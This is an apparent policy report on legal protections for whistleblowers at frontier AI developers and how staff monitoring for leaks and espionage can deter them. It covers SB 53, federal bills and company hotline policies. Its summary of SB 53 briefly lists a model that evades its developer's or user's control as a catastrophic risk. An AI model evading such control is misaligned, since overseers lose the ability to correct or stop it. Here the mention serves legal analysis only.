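SB 53 also protects some reports about dangers that break no law. Only a "covered employee" can make one, meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." She must have reasonable cause to believe that her employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially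 contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
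- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some serious dangers. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical about the cyberattack model, the evaluators expect tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below $1 billion. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law leaves out attacks a person directs the model to commit, however large. An employee in the hypothetical would probably be safer reporting the company's false statement about its tests than reporting the danger.

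An employee might not know whether SB 53 covers her or her employer. LawAI thinks the definition of a covered employee could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. The law covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its rules for large developers apply only to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as covered companies from public information, and only OpenAI as a large developer.

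A covered employee who suffers retaliation has fairly strong rights in court. She has to show that her report was a contributing factor in the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can order temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees in that decision.

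The fines are much weaker. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Other violations of SB 53 carry fines of up to $1 million each. Two whistleblower lawyers also object in *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that SB 53 does not expressly let employees recover lost income or compensation for distress. LawAI believes that an employee who sues would be entitled to damages. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, which supports LawAI's view when an employee reports a violation, but the right to damages is less certain when the report concerns only a danger.

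### SB 53's anonymous channel

SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously within the company. The company must send the employee monthly updates and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any the employee accuses.

As LawAI points out, the law does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, and the company will often be able to. The reporting channel itself may narrow the search. If 150 of a developer's 3,000 employees are covered by the law and only they can use the channel, an anonymous message rules out 95% of the staff before anyone searches a log.

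An employee may also use the channel properly and still lack protection. She can submit a report if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If a court finds the belief unreasonable, SB 53 gives her no claim when the company identifies and punishes her, so anonymity matters most to this employee.

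Reporting to the state does not guarantee confidentiality either. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, and the attorney general's annual statistics, due from January 2027, must not compromise employees' confidentiality. But the attorney general may forward a report to the legislature, the governor or other agencies, and LawAI found no requirement that the state's reporting channels keep an employee's identity confidential.

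SB 53 also gives developers a reason to monitor staff. A large developer must describe in its framework how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized transfer by "internal or external parties," and must then follow the framework. A developer that has committed to insider-risk monitoring in its framework could defend that monitoring as compliance with the same act that protects whistleblowers.

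### Late changes to SB 53

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and employees in any role. The San Francisco Public Press traced the narrower wording to amendments in early September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. A California State Assembly analysis also lists the removal of contractors among the changes. In the Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a spokesman for the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said the amendments came out of talks involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

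Some early supporters of the bill were disappointed. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the limits. He argued that some people would use the protection unfairly if too many had it, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets.

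Gandhi's concern about unfair reports has some experimental support, since protection increased both true and false reports in Mechtenberg and colleagues' laboratory study. His argument about secrets is weaker, because SB 53 protects reports to the government and within the company. Including contractors would not have protected anyone who gave secrets to a newspaper or a competitor.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. The San Francisco Public Press overstated the law's limits when it reported that protection applies mostly after harm has occurred. It cited the definition of "critical safety incident," under which three of the four types require actual harm, but that definition determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. An employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief, not proof, so Rosenberg's "crystal ball" exaggerates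 the standard. One threshold is also lower than in an earlier draft, which LawAI described as requiring a risk to more than 100 people.

### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower statute, Labor Law section 740, is broader. It covers many independent contractors and protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if no one has broken a law. LawAI notes that the danger can be to a single person.

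New York's RAISE Act regulates the same kind of developers as SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It leaves whistleblower protection to existing labor law, the San Francisco Public Press reported. It should still help whistleblowers, because employees will be able to report violations of the new duties it creates. One such duty is to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

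Section 740 generally requires a whistleblower to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer about the problem and give it a chance to fix it before she goes to a public body. Exceptions include imminent and serious danger and cases where she reasonably expects a supervisor to destroy evidence. If no exception applies, a whistleblower who wants to stay anonymous may have to identify herself to the company to keep her protection.

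Illinois also protects employees who report substantial and specific dangers. Most AI researchers work in California, though, so they cannot normally rely on either state's law.

### The SEC's rule and the 2024 complaint about OpenAI

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation. It applies to private companies as well as public ones.

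OpenAI insiders relied on this rule in their July 2024 complaint, which alleged that the company's agreements made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower awards and get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. If so, an employee could have broken her contract just by contacting the SEC. The insiders did not need to show that OpenAI had punished anyone, because an agreement can impede reporting before anyone makes a report.

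According to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion in awards to more than 444 whistleblowers since 2012. The average is about $5 million each, although a few very large awards probably raise it. An employee who risks $2 million in pay and equity might report a securities violation for the award alone. SB 53 offers no comparable reward for reporting a dangerous model.

Rule 21F-17 is worded broadly enough that it might cover some surveillance. In January 2017 the SEC fined HomeStreet, a Seattle bank, $500,000 over its accounting and its treatment of whistleblowers. When the agency began asking questions, the bank assumed somebody had complained and tried to find out who. It also suggested to one person it suspected that it might not pay their legal costs. The case suggests that a company takes a legal risk if it uses leak tracing to find out who contacted the SEC. It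 does not establish that a search alone breaks the rule, because it also involved the threat over legal costs and restrictive severance agreements.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and listed AI developers

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud or violations of SEC rules. It became more important to AI safety staff when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026.

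Suppose a publicly traded developer tells investors that it tests every model under its safety framework, and an employee has evidence that it skipped the tests. She could report a possible fraud on shareholders. If the company had told investors about the skipped tests, her case under this law would be much weaker, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

Courts and officials at first read the act narrowly. According to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), the Labor Department's readings led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the act to subsidiaries in 2010, which should help staff at Google DeepMind, whose parent company is listed. The Supreme Court later ruled that the act also protects employees of a listed company's contractors.

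The act also requires listed companies to provide a confidential, anonymous channel for concerns about accounting and auditing. A failed cyberattack test is an accounting concern only if it affects what the company reports to investors.

### Confidentiality under EU law

The EU's Whistleblower Directive bars companies and authorities from revealing a whistleblower's identity, without her explicit consent, to anyone except the staff authorized to handle reports. The ban also covers information from which someone could deduce who she is. It does not apply to disclosures that the law requires in an investigation or court case. EU countries must penalize people who violate the ban, or who hinder or try to hinder a report.

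Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the act. According to Kodama and Chen, employees with contracts under EU law have enforceable protection from August 2026. An engineer at OpenAI's Dublin office may have this protection, but a colleague in San Francisco who works on the same model probably does not.

The directive also requires companies to keep unauthorized staff out of their reporting channels. A developer that let its security team read messages to the hotline would probably break that rule. The law is less clear if the team works out from access logs who must have used the hotline, without opening it. The confidentiality duty mainly governs people who handle a report, and the team would have identified the person without handling one.

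OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how companies can comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign. Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They also promise to protect their models against insider threats. Like SB 53, the code therefore gives developers a reason to monitor the same people they must not punish for reporting.

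### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections that June as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In August, Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The original bill already covers contractors, although they credited the amendment with adding that protection.

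The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect an employee who reports any violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger." The bill has no threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion. No contract could waive the employee's rights, and an arbitration agreement could not stop her from seeking relief.

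Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to the words "appropriately respond," which would require an employee to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The company in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case could argue that its easily evaded safeguards were an appropriate response. The bill also does not cover reports of state-law violations, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California law unless she could also show a federal violation, a qualifying danger or a security lapse.

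Under the bill, an employee who proved retaliation would receive double back pay, which could affect the decision to report. The employee in the earlier example would lose $2 million if the company punished her, and she accepts at most a 10% risk of that. Suppose she earns $400,000 a year, would be out of work for two years during her case, and has a 50% chance of winning.

| Remedy | Expected recovery | Expected loss if punished | Highest acceptable risk |
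|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2,000,000 | 10% |
| Ordinary back pay | $400,000 | $1,600,000 | 12.5% |
| Double back pay | $800,000 | $1,200,000 | 16.7% |

If monitoring has raised her risk to 15%, she reports only if double back pay is available. This calculation leaves out legal costs, the strain of a lawsuit, and compensation for lost shares, which could matter even more at companies that pay largely in equity. Gitau and colleagues describe the law on unvested equity as unsettled and want the bill to cover it explicitly.

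The bill also might not protect an outside evaluator's employees if a developer retaliated against them, because they don't work for the developer and often don't work for one of its paid contractors either. The bill also doesn't list evaluators among the people to whom a developer's own staff may safely report. These gaps matter more as evaluators become common. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

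### Other bills in Congress

Some AI staff may already have federal protection because their employers sell to the government. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all worked with the Defense Department. Federal contractor law protects employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, although a court might only protect reports of dangers connected with government work. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, which would change who is protected at defense contractors from employees to "protected individuals," according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026).

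The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a part on whistleblower protections but could also weaken existing ones. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years but keep state laws that apply generally. Section 1102.5 would presumably survive as a general law. But if SB 53's duties lapsed, an employee who reported a company for ignoring its own safety framework might no longer be reporting a violation of state law. New federal duties in the draft would fill part of that gap.

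The main frontier AI bills of late 2026 would not override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, with the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

A regulator with the power to stop a launch could encourage reporting even without new whistleblower protections. An employee who reports to it has a better chance of success, so she can reasonably accept a greater risk of being identified. LawAI observed in early 2026 that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, and that California's attorney general had no clear mandate to intervene unless someone had broken the law.

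### Why retaliation law rarely reaches monitoring

A retaliation claim normally requires a protected report, some harm to the employee, and evidence that the report contributed to the harm. Monitoring can deter an employee before any of these exist. If she decides not to write to a regulator because she thinks the company reads her messages, the public loses her warning, but she has nothing to sue over because she has made no report and suffered no punishment.

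Even when monitoring detects a report, reading the report does not by itself reduce anyone's pay or rank. A court could treat a hostile interview with the security team as harassment or a threat, but a silent search of the logs is much harder to challenge, and the employee may never learn of it.

Monitoring can also help an employer defend itself after a dismissal. Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of breaking some minor information rule in any given week. A search of three years of records would then find at least one violation for

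1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶ ≈ 79%

of employees, if the weeks are independent. A company that wanted to dismiss a whistleblower could probably find a reason in her records. OpenAI attributed its October 2026 dismissals to the handling of information, and an outsider cannot tell whether such an explanation is genuine without knowing how the company treated similar conduct by others.

The burden of proof offers her some protection, because under SB 53 the company would have to show that it would have dismissed her anyway. That would be difficult if hundreds of colleagues had broken the same rule and kept their jobs. But she would first have to obtain the company's records of those colleagues' violations.

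Under US labor law, by contrast, surveillance of protected organizing can be illegal even if nobody loses a job, which is why the complaint against Google listed spying separately from the dismissals. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect AI whistleblowers in a similar way, by forbidding employers to impede, restrict or discourage protected reports, using the SEC's rule as a model.

That wording would probably cover a manager who warned staff that the company would trace anyone who called a regulator. Ordinary security monitoring is a harder case. It may discourage some reports, but a rule against everything that discourages reporting could also forbid measures that stop the theft of model weights. A court would probably have to ask what the monitoring was for and whether the company could have protected its secrets less intrusively.

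### A report she never sent

In a hypothetical case, an engineer in San Francisco tests models for cyberattack risks at a large developer covered by SB 53. She drafts a report to California's attorney general on her work laptop. Screening software flags the draft, the security team tells her director, and the next morning, before she has sent anything, he moves her to another project at the same pay. No such case at an AI developer has become public, but the technology for it exists.

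Her rights depend heavily on what the draft contains. Suppose it alleges that the company skipped tests its published framework requires. Skipping them would violate SB 53, so section 1102.5 applies. Kodama and Chen quote that section as forbidding retaliation "because the employer believes that the employee disclosed or may disclose information." The company moved her because it believed she might report a violation, and the software's alert is good evidence of that belief. She would still have to persuade a court that a transfer without a pay cut is serious enough to count as retaliation.

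Suppose the company ran every test it had promised, and her draft warns that the results are alarming. If no law has been broken, she needs SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk. That provision prohibits retaliation against an employee "for disclosing" information and does not mention one who may disclose it. Her lawyer could argue that protection must begin before she presses "send," or that the company was enforcing a policy that prevents disclosure. The company would reply that she had disclosed nothing and was still free to disclose, and it is uncertain which side would win.

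Other laws would treat the same unsent draft differently:

| Rule | Could it protect her before she sends the report? |
|---|---|
| New York Labor Law 740 | Possibly. It covers an employee who "threatens to disclose," but a private draft may not be a threat |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Possibly, if the draft was for the SEC, concerned securities and the transfer impeded the report |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Uncertain. It protects lawful acts "to provide information" about fraud, which might include drafting |
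| EU Whistleblower Directive | Possibly, through its penalties for hindering a report; it also lists a transfer of duties as a form of retaliation |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Uncertain. It protects lawful acts "in providing information" and does not mention drafts |

The Office of Special Counsel's warning about targeting drafts applies only to federal agencies, so it would not help her.

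Sending the report after the transfer would probably protect her against later punishment, but the company could argue that a report made on Wednesday cannot have caused a transfer on Tuesday. Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume that any punishment within 90 days after a protected report was retaliation, but that presumption would not cover the transfer, because it happened before the report.

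The transfer might also make the report less useful. If she loses access to the test results, she can no longer check her figures or answer a regulator's questions about later tests. If a California court found reasonable cause to believe the company had broken SB 53, it could order the company to return her to the project while her case continued, but the model might already have launched by then.

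The case becomes harder if the security team tells the director only that the software has rated her an insider risk, and he moves her without knowing about the draft. He could then truthfully testify that he did not act because of a report. Her lawyer would have to show that the draft led to the rating and the rating led to the move, and would need the company's records of what the software flagged and why.

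She would also have to suspect a connection. If the director tells her that the other project needs her skills, she may believe him and never call a lawyer.

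## Preventing leaks and theft without exposing people who report

A developer that never read its employees' messages would not have found the engineer's unsent draft, but it would also have had fewer ways to notice a colleague preparing to pass secrets to a foreign government. How much security conflicts with whistleblowing depends on which records a company needs to counter each threat and who inside the company may search them.

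### The case for watching staff

In October 2026 US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of planting an audio recorder, concealed in toilet paper, in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), he also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, allegedly to learn which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. According to the article, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. He has pleaded not guilty.

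This case is the best public argument for keeping records of what employees ask an internal assistant. Investigators presumably learned of the searches from the tool's logs, and an engineer would struggle to explain such searches as part of his job. But similar logs could show that another employee asked whether the law protects whistleblowers. The charging document also includes a surveillance camera image of a man looking behind the television where the recorder was, evidence that didn't require anyone to read a message.

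Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* that Anthropic told investors before its listing that it expects to remain a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities." Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join. A background check may catch an applicant using a false identity, but it can't detect pressure that begins after hiring, such as a foreign government threatening an engineer's family. Developers therefore need some way to notice theft by people they have already vetted.

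A thief has to succeed only once, because the developer cannot take back a copied model. Suppose a theft would cost the company $10 billion, and monitoring cuts the chance of one from 2% a year to 1%. The monitoring is then worth $100 million a year to the company. The public benefits too, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. But if the same monitoring deters an employee from warning about a dangerous launch, most of the harm may fall on outsiders, and the company has little financial reason to count that harm.

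OpenAI's own staff have complained of too little security. Five people told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that employees had raised the issue with top leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some thought afterwards that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. One source said that a senior executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

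People who give such warnings may need protection themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, has said that human resources gave him an official warning for sharing his memo on foreign espionage with the board, according to a summary of his interview in *OpenAI #8*, on the blog thezvi. An employee can want her company to guard its secrets more closely and still fear retaliation for reporting that its security is weak.

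Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made a different argument in a 2024 reply to the "Right to Warn" letter; thezvi quotes the reply. Achiam accepted that most professions that manage risk end up with some kind of whistleblower protection, but he wrote that disclosing confidential information from AI developers, "however well-intentioned, can be outright dangerous," and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will." He thought it would have been enough to ask for freedom to discuss risk without confidential material. He also feared for the "delicate and important trust equilibrium" in which leaders had let employees worry publicly about catastrophe and, he believed, asked for one thing in return: "Don't share confidential info."

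He is right about the danger. A tester who publishes the exact prompts that made a model plan a cyberattack also shows attackers how to do it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, conceded that the letter's demand to protect people who publish confidential information "is asking a lot," though he doubted that OpenAI had only one red line.

Achiam's objection applies mainly to publication. An employee who gives test results to a regulator in confidence has not exposed them to attackers. His argument is a good reason to keep technical details out of newspapers, but it does not justify searching for the person who called the regulator.

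### Which records each threat requires

The leak-tracing tool that Palazzolo described starts from a news article, so it wouldn't help catch a spy who copies model weights and gives nothing to the press. Although the risk of espionage is a strong reason for some kinds of monitoring, it is a weak reason to use this tool, which has worried would-be whistleblowers most.

| What the company is protecting | Controls that do most of the work | What reading conversations adds |
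|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Limits on outbound transfers; very few people with access | Little, apart from signs that someone is recruiting an employee |
| Source code and research methods | Separate repositories; alerts about unusual copying | Something, if an employee explains a method to outsiders on a company system |
| Product plans | Short distribution lists; access records | Something, if the leaker was careless |
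| Embarrassing news | Almost none | Often the only way to find the source |

Weights are the easiest to guard without reading messages, because they are so large. A model made up of a trillion numbers, each stored in one byte, would be a one-terabyte file. If an employee can send out only one gigabyte a day without approval, she would need 1,000 days to remove it. A letter to a regulator with a few pages of test results might take up 100 kilobytes, a ten-millionth of the size, so she could send it within the same limit without anyone reading it.

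A thief who administers the network may be able to switch such limits off, so a company would want two people to approve any change to them. A company that read everyone's messages might learn sooner that a foreign government is recruiting an employee, but the people involved probably use their own phones. A company can instead wait for a specific sign, such as a blocked transfer, before it reads anything.

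Code is smaller than model weights, and more people need access to it. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could see the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but they can now use AI agents to search it. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the weights. Splitting a repository protects the code without anyone having to read staff conversations, but it also means fewer people can notice problems in the code.

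Controls of this kind will not stop an engineer from memorizing an idea that takes three sentences to explain, and reading her Slack messages will not stop her from explaining it over dinner. Chat still needs some protection of its own because it can contain research. OpenAI, for example, used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, a code-hosting service. The company can restrict who opens those channels and check for bulk downloads without analyzing what employees say to each other.

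Hundreds of people may know a launch date, and any of them could leak it in a text message. Access records would therefore produce a long list of suspects. Reading staff messages might catch a leaker who wrote to a reporter from a work account, but the harm from the leak is mostly commercial and ends on launch day. A company could instead give each team a slightly different date and see which one appears in the news. This would trace the leak without searching the files of people who objected to a safety test.

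Leaks of embarrassing news are the hardest to trace by checking who opened a file. If executives ignore a warning in a meeting, the people who were there know about it without opening one. The security team may be able to find the source only by reading what those people wrote afterward. Leaks of this kind are also the most likely to be whistleblowing. Reading what staff write is therefore the most intrusive way to trace a leak, and it is most useful for secrets that there is the least security reason to protect.

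An article can also reveal a real technical secret, as the one about OpenAI's Astra model may have done. The developer then has a legitimate reason to look for the source before they disclose more. It needs rules for that search, because the people who knew the secret will include some who objected to it.

### Limits on what investigators can search

A company can keep a list of addresses for regulators, legislators, outside lawyers and the hotline, and have its software leave any message to or from them out of the index that investigators search. This is cheap, and a similar filter could have prevented much of the harm the FDA's contractors did.

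The list misses an employee's notes, her messages to colleagues and any draft she has not yet addressed. A language model could look for those by subject. Suppose it recognizes 95% of the relevant messages, and she writes 20 while preparing her report. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it hides all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

so an investigator would probably still be able to see at least one. The software must also hide messages silently. If a search result mentions four withheld messages from one employee, the investigator has learned that she wrote to a lawyer or a regulator. And because a thief could send stolen files to an invented law firm, the transfer limits should apply to excluded messages as well.

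An investigator's search would be narrower if he had to write down the suspected offense, the records he wants, the dates and the people, and get a second approval from someone outside the security department. In the earlier example of the leaked test schedule, he might get permission to see who opened three documents in the two weeks before the article. If he then wanted to read the email of the nine people who had opened all three, he would need to apply again and explain why.

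Such a rule might prevent searches like the one Aschenbrenner describes. According to thezvi's summary, a team went through all of his communications and found an alleged leak that was six months old. If that is accurate, a search limited to one known leak would not have covered it. OpenAI has disputed his explanation of his dismissal. A company with good reason to suspect someone may also need a wide search.

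Approval fails when the approver signs every request or accepts a purpose as vague as "protecting confidential information." It works better if the approver must refuse any search requested by someone the leaker criticized. A written form would also have required Staley, the Barclays chief executive, to show the clearance he told his security staff he had. In an emergency, such as someone copying model weights overnight, the security team should cut the connection without waiting for approval, then ask the next day for approval to read messages.

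The most direct safeguard is a ban on trying to identify anyone who reports a concern. Nobody would be allowed to use access records, writing style or camera footage to work out who had written to the hotline, the board or a regulator. The rule is easy to understand, which matters because an employee's decision to report depends on whether she believes she would be identified. The ban would need an exception for messages that threaten violence or attempt extortion.

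OpenAI's published policy comes close to this but doesn't go as far. It defines retaliation as adverse action taken against someone for using their rights under the policy, or to discourage people from raising concerns. Its examples include dismissal, demotion and isolating someone. They don't include a quiet search for whoever wrote a report, and OpenAI could argue that a search is not adverse action until the company acts against the person it finds.

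A ban on identifying people who report is hard to apply when a report and a leak concern the same facts. Suppose an employee tells the hotline that her company shortened its safety tests, and a colleague tells a journalist. A lawful search for the colleague would produce a list of nine people that includes her. The security team cannot take steps to protect her without knowing that someone used the hotline, but it should not be told. An outside lawyer could hold the list of reports, run the search and name someone to the company only after finding evidence of contact with the journalist. This is slow and expensive, so a company would probably reserve it for leaks that concern safety.

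### An auditor for the investigators

All of these rules depend on someone checking that they are followed. The search system can record each query, its stated reason and its results in a log that investigators cannot edit, and an outside auditor can review the log.

How much the auditor finds depends on how much she reads. Suppose the security team runs 500 searches in a year, five of them improper, and the auditor examines 50 chosen at random. The chance that her sample includes at least one of the five is about

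1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If she reads all 500, she will see every improper search but may not recognize it, because a hunt for a whistleblower can begin with a question that seems innocent, such as which documents mention a six-day test. To recognize one, she would need to know which names the team passed to managers and what happened to those people over the following year. For example, a case deserves a closer look if an employee loses a project two months after her name appears in a search.

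Developers have promised little auditing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, and seven got zero for internal audit. A company might have auditors that its plan does not mention. But a company that does not commit to an audit of its most dangerous models is unlikely to have offered one for its leak investigations.

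An auditor would see confidential searches about unreleased models, which makes her another possible source of leaks. She may also hesitate to criticize the client who pays her. Barclays had to tell its regulators about attempts to identify anonymous whistleblowers for three years, which avoids that conflict of interest. AI developers have no regulator with a comparable role.

### Hotlines run by other companies

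A hotline provider can withhold a report's technical details, such as the address of the computer that sent it, and pass on only the text. OpenAI says it introduced its round-the-clock Integrity Line in April 2024. Anthropic uses a platform from NAVEX, a company that sells reporting systems. Employees can usually answer follow-up questions through the same platform without giving their names.

A hotline provider cannot protect an employee from records that her employer keeps. If she opens the hotline's website on a work laptop, the company's network may log the visit. If she reports facts that only nine people know, anyone who reads the report can narrow its source to those nine. Hotlines should warn people about both risks and advise them to use a private device and leave out details that an investigator does not need at first.

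An employee may reveal her interest in reporting before she even finds the hotline. A former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when an employee took training on how to report, according to *AI Companies*. One account can't show how common this is, and the company may only have been tracking course completion. Companies could easily fix the problem by requiring everyone to take the training each year, so that taking it wouldn't suggest an employee was considering a report.

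It also matters who reads the report. OpenAI's Compliance team manages the Integrity Line and sends misconduct reports to one of several investigation teams. OpenAI lists Security as one of those teams and says staff can also take misconduct concerns to Global Security Investigations. The policy requires a check for conflicts of interest first. But if the security staff who handle these reports also trace leaks, they may receive an anonymous report full of specific facts and have the means to find out who knew them. Separating the two jobs would remove the temptation to identify the reporter, and a company of OpenAI's size could afford to do it.

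An anonymous channel open only to the staff SB 53 covers would narrow the list of people who could have written a report. OpenAI seems to avoid this problem because it does not restrict who may use its line for concerns under that law, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). A report could then have come from anybody in the company, although its contents might still narrow the list.

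### Written rules for outside evaluators

An employee who works with an outside evaluator needs to know in advance what she may disclose. A useful rule would specify who may talk to evaluators, which channels they may use, what kinds of detail they must remove, and who can settle a doubtful case the same day. It would also commit the company not to punish anyone for a conversation that stayed within the rule.

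The rule would help security too. If the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had used an approved channel that kept records, instead of disappearing messages, those records might have shown whether the dismissals were justified.

It is harder to decide whether the company itself should be allowed to read that channel. Employees may not mention a problem their managers would rather hide if the company can see their messages, but someone could use a channel the company can't read to send out secrets. The evaluator could keep the messages and release them only to investigate a specific suspected leak, and the company could limit the size of attachments.

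Written rules will always lag behind events, as Korbak said they did during the Hugging Face investigation, and the next incident will probably raise something they don't cover. If a company responded by requiring approval for every contact with the evaluator, managers would know exactly who was talking to it and could stop anyone they distrusted. It would be safer to let an employee who has asked for guidance answer the evaluator's questions by default when the rules don't cover the situation, as long as she leaves out weights, code and technical methods.

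### What five developers have published

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) rated nine AI companies' reporting policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The table combines these scores with those in its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025).

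| Company | What it has published | What is known about anonymity | Score, November 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Anonymous reports through an outside platform | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | No marks for anonymous two-way reporting | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Its full policy | Anonymous reports; no access to identifying metadata | 4.8 | 5.4 |
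| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | Plans an anonymous option for AI risks | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No policy | No marks for anonymous two-way reporting | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These averages are less precise than they look. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI states in its policy that it can communicate with people who use the Integrity Line while they stay anonymous. The zero seems to be a mistake, unless the institute applied a stricter test that it did not explain. Google's score is based largely on the company's own survey answers. Google got 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media but 2 for making its policy easy to find, so employees and outsiders have to take much of that protection on trust.

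OpenAI's policy is the most complete of the five. In its preliminary review of the January 2026 version, AIWI found that OpenAI had fully or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The policy now promises to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and, unless there are extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30. For some kinds of complaint, OpenAI may also check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after it closes the case, but a company could easily escape such a check by waiting two months to punish someone. The institute's standard is at least 12 months, and no company met it.

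AIWI also found no appeals process and no promise to publish results. Only the policy's appendix for the European Union requires a reporter's consent before OpenAI shares her identity beyond authorized staff. Elsewhere, OpenAI promises to share information only with a limited number of people who need to know, which leaves the company to decide who they are.

The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records that Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025, a month after telling the institute that it was not public. The policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks, and leaves other misconduct to policies that were then unpublished. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists three channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system, a general forum for suggestions, and an anonymous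 channel for reporting violations of its commitments under that framework. It is unclear whether an employee could use the anonymous channel to report that the framework itself is too weak.

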